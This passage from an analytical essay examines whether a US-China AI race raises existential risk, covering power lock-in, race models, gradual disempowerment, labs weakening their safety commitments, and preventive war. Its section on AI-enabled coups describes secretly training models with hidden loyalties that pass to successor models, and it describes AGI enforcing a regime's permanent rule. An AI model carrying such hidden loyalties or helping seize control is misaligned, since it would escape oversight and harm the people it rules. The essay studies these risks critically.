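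If factories matter most, China is in a better position than one would judge from its AI models. It is the world's largest manufacturer, and according to Aschenbrenner, it built roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. One commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers industrial capacity the most likely source of a large military advantage from AI, and calls the idea of a decisive advantage "tremendously underexamined". An industrial lead would probably grow over years, giving other countries time to respond.

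A country might also gain permanent control peacefully. The essay *How to make the future better* suggests that a country with a temporary lead could claim unowned resources in space. The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a country that captured a large part of it could outgrow every other without a war. But rivals would probably see such a large project being built and try to copy or stop it.

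The first AGI might also change "not much", according to MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, because bottlenecks might slow its effects while competitors caught up. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes the writer Gwern Branwen asking supporters of racing what they would do with a lead of a year or two. Once one country had built AGI, others would know it was possible and could imitate or steal it. The winner could keep its lead only by stopping them, probably by force.

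### Whether China would try to rule the world

Aschenbrenner admits he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. He bases his fears on its record, including its detention of a million Uyghurs, its suppression of Hong Kong and its aim of taking Taiwan.

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Arjun Panickssery argues that warnings about Chinese AI confuse three outcomes. China might overthrow other governments, become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system, or use AI to protect its own government from overthrow by foreigners. Only the first would give it control of the world, and Panickssery sees little sign that China wants this. It has one foreign military base, while the United States has more than 700. It spends 1.7% of its GDP on its armed forces, half the American share, and has rarely backed coups abroad. He adds that it has never attacked a country it does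 not border.

Readers objected that an empire can grow by conquering one neighbour after another. The claim that China has fought only near home is also wrong, because a Chinese fleet fought a war in Sri Lanka in the fifteenth century. Since 1949, Chinese forces have fought in Korea, against India and Vietnam, and on the Soviet border. One reader argued that China has fought only near home because it could not send large forces across an ocean, and Panickssery partly concedes this. A European in 1895 could have dismissed the United States as a distant country with almost no army, and would soon have been wrong.

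China's relative restraint while it was weaker is poor evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage. Its repression at home is not much better evidence, because many governments that mistreat their own citizens have no plans to rule foreigners.

A government could come to dominate its rivals out of fear, even if it had no ambition to do so. If it had a temporary lead, it would know that its rivals might soon have equally powerful AI, and it might take control of their programmes to protect itself. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". Chinese officials could reasonably read that as a plan for American domination, and if they were ahead, they could justify their own plan the same way.

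### How AI could make a dictatorship permanent

A rival's rule over the world would be an existential catastrophe only if it lasted, and the worst totalitarian regimes of the past were short-lived. In excerpts from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and that China began to relax after Mao's death. He asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether these were merely unlucky.

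Caplan argues that how long a totalitarian state lasts depends mainly on succession. Each new leader must believe in the system, but likely successors lose faith when they can see richer and freer countries abroad. A world government would have no such countries outside its borders. North Korea suggests that a totalitarian state can sometimes survive succession even when such countries exist. The Kim family handed over power in 1994 and 2011 with a rich democracy next door.

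In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a chance below 1%, using what the organisation calls a highly simplified calculation. Both figures are rough guesses, and Caplan made his long before today's AI existed.

80,000 Hours lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of a totalitarian state's collapse. A regime that already ruled the world would face no foreign armies, and AI could greatly reduce the threat from resistance and failed succession.

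Resistance often succeeds when the ruler's own forces stop obeying. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell from power within days. Robotic soldiers and police would not change sides if their designers had made them loyal to the ruler alone. Organising an uprising would be harder too, because AI systems could read every message and assess every citizen for signs of dissent. MacAskill thinks even these measures might become unnecessary, because most members of later generations may be AI systems, and rulers could design them, and perhaps human children too, to approve of the regime.

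AI may also solve the harder problem of succession. In the Forethought paper, MacAskill summarises a method from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The rulers write a constitution and train an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. They put the AGI in charge of the army and the police, or design all military and police robots to obey the constitution. They store copies of the AGI's weights in many places so that no single disaster can destroy it. From time to time, they reload the original version to check that newer systems, which change as they learn, still have the same goal.

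A dictator might prefer to stay in charge personally. Medicine developed with AI could greatly extend his life, or he could train an AI to imitate him closely. MacAskill imagines Stalin training such an AI in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that lock-in occurs when some feature of the future goes from very uncertain to much less uncertain. A regime could therefore rewrite its laws every decade and still be locked in, provided that the same group's values always decided the new laws.

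The rulers would not need all of these methods at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who are secure for 10 years, use that time to become secure for another 20, and use those to become secure for 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it works because the regime's risk of falling keeps shrinking. A regime with a 1% chance of falling every decade has about a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving for ten thousand. But if the chance of falling is 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, and halves in each later period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling.

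### What could still end such a regime

A regime that relied on AI for its security would first have to solve the alignment problem. Otherwise, its rulers could write one constitution and accidentally train an AGI to enforce something else. They would then lose power along with everyone else, perhaps forever, instead of securing permanent Chinese rule. Their backups would not help if every copy had the same fault.

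The early years would also be dangerous for the rulers. Until machines could do everything, the rulers would depend on engineers, officers and technicians, any of whom might realize that the rulers were about to gain permanent control. Senior members of the Party would have a strong reason to resist a leader who planned to live indefinitely. When China ended presidential term limits in 2018, Xi Jinping's colleagues could accept the change knowing that he would eventually die.

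Even a completely secure dictator could give up power or change his mind. MacAskill accepts this but does not count on it, because a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. MacAskill also thinks that people who seek that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

Rival powers might also survive. One reader of MacAskill's summary pointed out that several undying institutions with conflicting values might fight and evolve instead of settling into a fixed order. MacAskill also considers the possibility that technology will eventually make defence far easier than attack, so that several powers could hold what they had indefinitely. China's government might become permanent within its own borders without ever controlling other countries.

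AI could remove most of the causes that have ended dictatorships, so the fact that past ones were short-lived is weak evidence about how long future ones would last. If one state gained control of the world, a regime lasting several centuries seems quite plausible. Permanent control is much harder to argue for, because a single unforeseen flaw could end it.

### How bad a Chinese-led future would be

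Ord counts a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe if it is an "unrecoverable dystopia", meaning a civilisation locked into a terrible form "with little or no value". According to the EA Forum's page on dystopias, he distinguishes those that nobody wants, those that only some people want and those that most people want. Popular approval would therefore not rule out a dystopia, especially if the rulers had designed the population.

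Not everyone who prefers an American victory fears dystopia. A commenter on *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* distinguishes the worry that a future under Chinese control would be worth less from the worry that Chinese developers would be more likely to lose control of their AI. This section covers only the first worry.

Much of this debate has taken place on internet forums. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, critics of the Chinese Communist Party point to the police state in Xinjiang, censorship and the absence of free elections. Some of them worry less about present cruelty than about whether mistakes could be corrected. They argue that American voters would have several chances to change their government before anyone gained permanent control, and that journalists and courts could expose its actions.

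MacAskill thinks that moral progress often depends on open debate. The campaign against slavery began with a small minority whose views were rejected by most people in power, and a government with the Party's control over speech could have silenced them. People living under such a government might be rich and peaceful and still never discover what they were doing wrong. If the best futures depend on moral discoveries that nobody has yet made, a world under that government could lose most of its potential.

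Scott Alexander argues for worrying less in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He contends that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared they would revolt. Nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled superintelligence, so the ruler would have no reason to build camps. Wealth might also be so abundant that the ruler could make everyone comfortable at almost no cost to himself.

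This seems right about repression that comes from fear. But some rulers persecute people out of ideology or for pleasure, and they would be free to continue. Security would also remove a reason for treating people well, since rulers who fear revolt sometimes make concessions to prevent it.

Participants in the forum debate also disagree about how the Party would share its wealth. Some expect it to distribute the gains from AI more equally than the United States would, where billionaires might keep most of them. Others reply that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industry rather than consumers, even in a recession.

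The Party's values changed when Deng Xiaoping opened the economy, but that is not much reason to expect a permanent version of its system to improve. Deng came to power after Mao died, and a regime that had used AI to avoid succession would have removed the event that made his reforms possible. The Party's history does give reason to doubt that its present system will last.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against treating the value of the future as all or nothing. A world in which nearly everyone lived well but nobody could challenge the Party might have 60% of the value humanity could otherwise have achieved, which would be an enormous loss but perhaps not a "drastic" one. Someone who cares more about freedom and moral progress might put the figure at 5%, which would make the loss nearly as bad as extinction. Forecasts about AI can't settle this disagreement because it is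 about values.

### The same argument about the United States

Chinese officials can make every step of this argument against the United States, and their case for the first step is stronger. If leading in AI brings a decisive advantage, the American government is more likely to get it, because the United States currently leads. The United States also has military bases around the world and a history of overthrowing foreign governments. Panickssery suggests that some Americans who fear Chinese AI really fear that China will become impossible to overthrow.

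American elections and courts are real safeguards, but mainly for Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. In the discussion of Panickssery's post, a Russian emigrant recalled objecting that Anthropic had ruled out only *domestic* mass surveillance. Several Americans replied that he should be more willing to accept American surveillance. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, written from the viewpoint of a citizen of an American ally, still slightly favors an American victory but says that it could easily end in a permanent oligarchy. It also cites a Gallup poll in which the United States and China both had negative net approval around the world.

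Locking in even good values could be dangerous. MacAskill imagines the United States winning and using AI to enforce institutions based on its founders' ideas, which might then last for an extremely long time. But the constitution of 1789 protected slavery, so a machine that enforced it as written, with no possibility of amendment, would have been a disaster. Aschenbrenner says that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and so trusts error correction, experimentation and competition. That is a strong reason to fear a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence, and also a reason to fear an American one unless Americans gave the rest of the world some power over it.

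American world rule would probably be less dangerous than Chinese world rule as long as the United States remained a democracy, because more people could object to a mistake and remove those responsible. But the AI that made American world rule possible could also end American democracy.

### Seizure of power at home

Rulers have always needed workers to pay taxes, officials to run the state and soldiers to defend it, any of whom can refuse. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a post on LessWrong, AI that reliably obeys its operators could remove this need and produce states that do not answer to their citizens. Citizens would still have a vote, but they could no longer back it up by going on strike or refusing to fight.

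*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes several ways a small group could take power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Employees of an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and that model might pass its hidden loyalty on to successors it helped build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack the armed forces or develop new weapons. An executive could do some of this, as could a president or a general.

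In most countries a coup of this kind would be a national disaster rather than an existential one, because whoever seized the government would still face the rest of the world. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. But in a country that already had a decisive strategic advantage, a coup would also be a takeover of the world. A coup would probably change less in China, where a few men already hold most of the power, than in the United States.

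Some proposals for beating China would make an American coup easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress in 2024 to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now compete, so a conspirator in one company would face rivals with AI of similar strength. A single national project would put the best systems under one chain of command, and whoever controlled it would face no domestic rival with comparable AI.

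## How a rival's progress makes other states less careful

A rival's progress can also raise the risk of an existential catastrophe indirectly, by frightening another country into neglecting safety in its own laboratories.

The first atomic bomb is a partial precedent. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that he privately urged the government to delay the work to allow more calculations and tests. The project went ahead, partly because American officials did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb. Germany never came close, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known this. Even a failing programme can therefore make other countries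 hurry. But Germany surrendered two months before the first American test in July 1945, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain the decision to hold that test. By then the physicists had also calculated that the atmosphere was very unlikely to ignite.

### The basic race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a mathematical model to work out how much danger competition could add. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has these parts:

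- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- **Safety level (s)** is how many precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). Each team chooses its own.
- **The winner** is the team with the highest score, which is c − s. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- **The chance of disaster** is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. The losers' safety levels do not matter, because they never finish their AI.
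- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing, from 0 to 1. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, a weaker team usually can't make up the difference in skill by abandoning its precautions. If μ is close to 0, the least careful team nearly always wins.

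Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by d. If the leader's safety level is s, it succeeds with probability s, so a laggard that accepts defeat gets s × (1 − e) on average. To overtake, the laggard must lower its own safety level to just below s − d, which makes its average payoff just below s − d too. The two options are equally good when s = d/e, and if the leader is any more careful than that, the laggard gains by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1.

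With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the leader in this second case raised its safety level to 0.8, the laggard's expected payoff would be 0.4 from accepting defeat and about 0.5 from overtaking. It would overtake, and the chance of disaster would be about 50% instead of the 20% the leader had hoped for.

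When the leader chooses d/e, the laggard never finishes its AI, so any disaster happens in the leader's laboratory. The laggard contributes to the risk only by being close behind. If the United States is ahead, for example, Chinese progress makes an American accident more likely, and the reverse is true if China is ahead.

The model leaves out the danger that would exist without competition. In the model, a team with no rivals would choose total safety and face no risk, but real developers do not know how to make advanced AI completely safe. A lead of 0.3 also does not correspond to a number of months, so we cannot use the model to estimate the chance of disaster from the current American lead.

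### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everything. For n teams, the safety levels are as follows, with a maximum of 1:

- If nobody knows anything, every team chooses μ/(en).
- If teams know only their own capability, a team with capability x chooses x/(en − e + 1).
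- If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses d/e, where d is its lead over the next team.

The formula for total ignorance comes from balancing two effects of a small cut in a team's safety level, s. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does one time in n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en).

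Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster. If μ is 2, the results are:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has little reason to cut corners, because it may be so far ahead or behind that doing so would not change the result. If teams know only their own capability, weak ones take more risks. But a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is fairly unusual. If all teams know each other's capabilities as well, even a strong team takes risks when another is close behind, and two strong teams are often close.

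Knowing a rival's capabilities can sometimes lower the risk. If μ and e are both 0.5, two teams have a 78% chance of disaster when they know only their own capabilities and a 67% chance when they also know each other's. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

The United States and China can test each other's released AI systems but know much less about unreleased ones. According to this model, learning from such tests that they are nearly level could make both countries less careful, especially if enmity between them is high.

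### What later models changed

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and use a number called decisiveness to measure how reliably a better score leads to victory. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is 52% when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6, and more than 99% when it is 50.

Races are usually safer when luck matters more, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances less. Luck also changes the effect of information. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are close and take more risks, or that they are far apart and compete less. In the example the three researchers plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6.

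They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology refines an existing one. Much of today's AI development fits this description, since companies improve their models partly by putting more computing power into methods that already work. If superintelligence requires an unpredictable discovery, decisiveness will be lower and states will have less reason to rush.

Their historical examples show how information can cause or prevent a race. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States learned that it was slightly behind, sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. Soviet boasts about missiles were harder to check. American air force officials estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States quickly built its own in response. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered that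 the Soviet Union had 4. These cases fit the theory, but they mainly show governments working faster and give little evidence of how much safety those governments gave up.

The original model also allows only the winner to cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the danger grows if the loser's tests can cause one too. Each state's own precautions then protect it less, since the other state may cause a disaster anyway, so it has less reason to take them.

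*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close may gamble on an unsafe version because this is its best chance of winning, but the danger falls if it catches up. In the original model, by contrast, a smaller lead always makes the leader less careful.

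The same three researchers found that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and neither state will use it. Safety research reduces the chance to 10%, and one state decides the risk is now worth taking and uses the system. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 10%. This is a reason to share safety research carefully, but hardly a reason to stop it, since a large enough improvement would still reduce the total danger.

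### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Other researchers simplify the choice further and ask only whether each country races or holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer holding back together to racing each other. In a trust dilemma, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. Reassurance can prevent a race in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country will race even if it fully trusts its rival to hold back.

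*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how one game turns into the other. The report, written for RAND, an American research organisation, assumes that one of two countries will build AGI. The country that builds it first gets a benefit of A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If both develop AI at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates by neglecting safety, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of accidents, misuse and conflict.

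Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, so the expected gain is (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what the RAND researchers call a coordination game, which here has the same structure as a trust dilemma.

For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, accelerating alone brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 80, or 16. If accelerating costs 10, each country wants to accelerate even if the other holds back. If it costs 20, neither wants to accelerate unless it expects the other to accelerate.

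Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to superintelligence is attractive on the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that this same assumption makes the race a trust dilemma. AI powerful enough to defeat every army in the world would also be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed to get that far ahead would make losing control more likely.

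Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion in steps. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, and then change one number at a time:

1. They lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, because racing increases the risk of catastrophe.
2. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser.
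3. They raise the payoff when both hold back from 3 to 5, because of the benefits of cooperation and deterrence.

The table below gives one country's payoff in each case. Only the order of the numbers within a row matters.

| Version | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, start | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
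| After step 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| After step 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| After step 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |
| Abraham and colleagues' model, c = 10 | 60 | 66 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Abraham and colleagues' model, c = 20 | 60 | 56 | 40 | 24 | Trust dilemma |

A prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma only if racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint, so making a mutual race more dangerous is not enough. Racing alone can become the worse option if a single racer could also cause a catastrophe, if winning is worth less than people thought, or if mutual restraint brings larger benefits. The value of winning depends heavily on whether it brings dominance, and agreements between countries could change the other payoffs.

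After step 2, a country would still never do worse by racing, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. If its rival held back, the country would get 3 whether or not it raced. If its rival raced, it would get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Restraint becomes the better choice only in step 3, which assumes that cooperation or deterrence works well. They could have reached a trust dilemma without that assumption. In step 1, they count the extra danger only when both countries race, although a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI. If they had also subtracted 1 from the payoff for racing alone, it would be 2 after step 2, less than the 3 for mutual restraint.

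*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country's best choice is to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new AI weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI.

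Repeated rounds have a more mixed effect in the RAND model, where countries choose each round whether to accelerate or hold back until one of them builds AGI, and earn money from AI along the way. In the example with a cost of 10, the gain from accelerating alone exceeds the cost by 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as holding back earns about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, holding back must earn 6 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer. Restraint may be hard even early on, since companies that move faster often earn more.

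### When the rival is already racing

In the RAND example, a country whose rival is already racing gets 60 − c by racing too and 44 − c by holding back. Racing is better by 16, however large c is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) calls this the cancellation effect. A disaster would hurt both countries whoever caused it, so its size doesn't affect the choice between deploying AGI first and letting the rival do so.

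Tan concludes that countries may rationally deploy AGI even when they expect it to do more harm than good, and that this happens under a wider range of conditions as the possible disaster gets worse. A serious accident short of extinction would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would remain.

This reasoning is much weaker if the rival might hold back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, whoever deploys it. A safe victory is worth 10, a safe defeat is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −D. Deploying first is then worth 8 − 0.2D. If the rival is certain to deploy, waiting is worth −0.2D, so deploying is better by 8 however large D is. But if there is a 10% chance that the rival will never deploy, waiting is worth −0.18D, which is better than deploying when D is more than 400. A government should therefore wait if it considers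 the disaster more than 40 times as bad as victory is good, which seems reasonable if the disaster is extinction.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is still rational. The United States believes building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. If American leaders think these outcomes are equally bad, they will choose the 10% risk. They would hold back if the chance of China building superintelligence fell below 10%. They might also hold back if they thought extinction was much worse than defeat. The physicist Arthur Compton took that view of the atomic bomb, saying it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

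Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include this possibility by letting a catastrophe be far worse than losing. Each country can pause to maximise safety, or race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. There are four possible results:

- If both countries fear catastrophe enough, both pause.
- If neither fears it enough, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
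- In between, they may face a trust dilemma, in which they pause or race together.
- The leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

Americans who oppose a pause often fear the last result, with China as the country that is behind. If China were ahead, the United States would face the same temptation. A pause becomes easier if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if neither country is sure it can win. The 15% figure is an assumption based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

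Roussel and colleagues think people are becoming more afraid of superintelligence, which should make a pause more likely. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But a race depends on what governments believe, and one unworried government is enough to start it. In the RAND example, if one country rates the harm from accelerating at 10 and the other rates it at 20, the first accelerates whatever its rival does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it accelerates too once it expects the first to do so.

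Several of the papers that favour restraint share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Dung co-wrote the paper by Roussel and colleagues, and two of its other authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### Handing decisions to AI step by step

In all these models, someone builds a powerful AI that either works or causes a disaster. The models leave out a gradual handover of control to AI, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list as a catastrophic risk, drawing on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

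In one hypothetical case, officers in two rival states approve every order for military supplies. State A lets an AI system approve routine orders, and its troops receive supplies within hours instead of days. State B does the same to keep up. State A then lets AI decide where to send its units, because human officers cannot respond as quickly as State B's systems. Over the next twenty years, both states also let AI set their budgets, run their factories and draft their laws. Either state could bring back human approval, but it would then be slower than its rival. Eventually, few people understand the decisions well enough to resume making them.

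Each decision to give AI more control resembles a small prisoner's dilemma. Both states might prefer to keep people in charge, but each gains by giving AI a little more control than the other does. Better alignment research would not solve this problem and might speed up the transfer of control by making AI more trustworthy.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that once governments and companies no longer needed people's work or taxes, they could keep growing and competing while paying less and less attention to what people wanted. This could happen without anyone seizing power, and even presidents and chief executives might no longer be able to change course. It would be an existential catastrophe if people could never regain control and their lives became much worse than they could have been.

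A slow process gives people more chances to notice a problem and stop it. Leaders also like to keep power. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, has strong reasons not to hand important decisions to systems it cannot control. But laws and institutions change slowly too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that good laws need public debate, which a race discourages by making governments and companies more secretive.

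This path does not require a foreign rival, because American companies would replace employees with AI to compete with one another even if China had no AI industry. A rival state probably has the most influence on armed forces, where being slower could mean defeat, and on governments deciding whether to restrain their own companies.

### Whether rivalry has weakened safeguards

The American government has often cited competition with China as a reason to loosen or oppose AI rules. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety-test results. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. In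 December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

China may not have been the main cause. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had already promised to repeal Biden's order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Many Republicans also oppose regulating industries in which China is not a serious competitor.

The loosening was also far from complete. The Action Plan supports research on controlling AI, as well as government tests of advanced models for national security risks. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, although its supporters had argued that it would help the United States compete with China. California and New York enacted safety laws for the largest developers later that year.

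Companies use the same argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed restrictions on copyrighted training material on the grounds that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. Copyright rules have little to do with existential risk, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly.

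The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, under pressure from competitors. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is close to what the race models predict, although a company can also make the same argument when it simply wants more freedom.

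Faster development can reduce safety even if a company keeps all its rules. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff in 2025 to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Longer hours don't necessarily mean fewer tests, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum calculate that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more powerful one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. Faster progress provides those systems sooner but leaves less time to learn from each one.

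Some companies have accepted delays or extra costs despite the competition. Anthropic, for example, applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, held back Claude Mythos Preview and suspended risky cyber tests. China kept its content checks on public chatbots and in September 2025 began requiring labels on AI-generated material, but neither rule provides much evidence about whether Chinese laboratories have become less careful about losing control of AI.

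Competition has clearly weakened some companies' safety promises, but much of that competition is among American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be trying to beat one another if China stopped developing AI. The safety researchers Tan cites, who resigned from leading laboratories in 2024, complained that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety.

China matters more when someone proposes a rule for all American AI companies. Congress could require them all to run the same tests, so that none would lose ground to another by being careful, but it could not impose those tests on Chinese companies. When campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, replied that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report.

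## How a rival's AI programme could lead to war

A government that fears a rival's AI may try to stop the rival instead of racing it. One way is a preventive attack, which aims to keep a rival from becoming stronger later, unlike a pre-emptive attack, which responds to a strike that seems imminent. Israel made a preventive attack in 1981, when its aircraft destroyed an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq that it feared would help Iraq build a bomb. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear weapons programme in the early 1960s, but the United States never did, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

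To cause an existential catastrophe through war, a rival's AI programme would first have to frighten another state into attacking, or make a crisis over something else harder to control. The fighting would then have to become nuclear or similarly destructive, and humanity would have to be unable to recover. The AI need not malfunction, or even exist yet, because the attacker acts on what it expects.

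### Why a promise may not prevent an attack

War does so much damage that two states could usually both do better by agreeing on roughly the outcome they expect from fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, in which one side will later have both the power and a motive to break the agreement.

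In an example with invented numbers, states A and B are disputing something worth 100 a year for ten years, or 1,000 in total. If they fight in the first year, each has a 50% chance of winning all of it, and each loses 100 from the war whoever wins. Each state can therefore expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 100, or 400, from fighting. Both would do better under a peaceful division that gave A 450 and B 550.

But B will have superintelligence by the end of the first year. In any later war, A would have only a 5% chance of winning the remaining 900, so it would expect 0.05 × 900 − 100, or −55, which is worse than giving up everything without a fight. Even if B sincerely promises now to let A have 45 a year, nothing would stop B from taking everything from the second year on. A can therefore count on at most the first year's 100. It expects 400 from fighting now, so it attacks, and both sides can expect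 less than the peaceful division would have given them.

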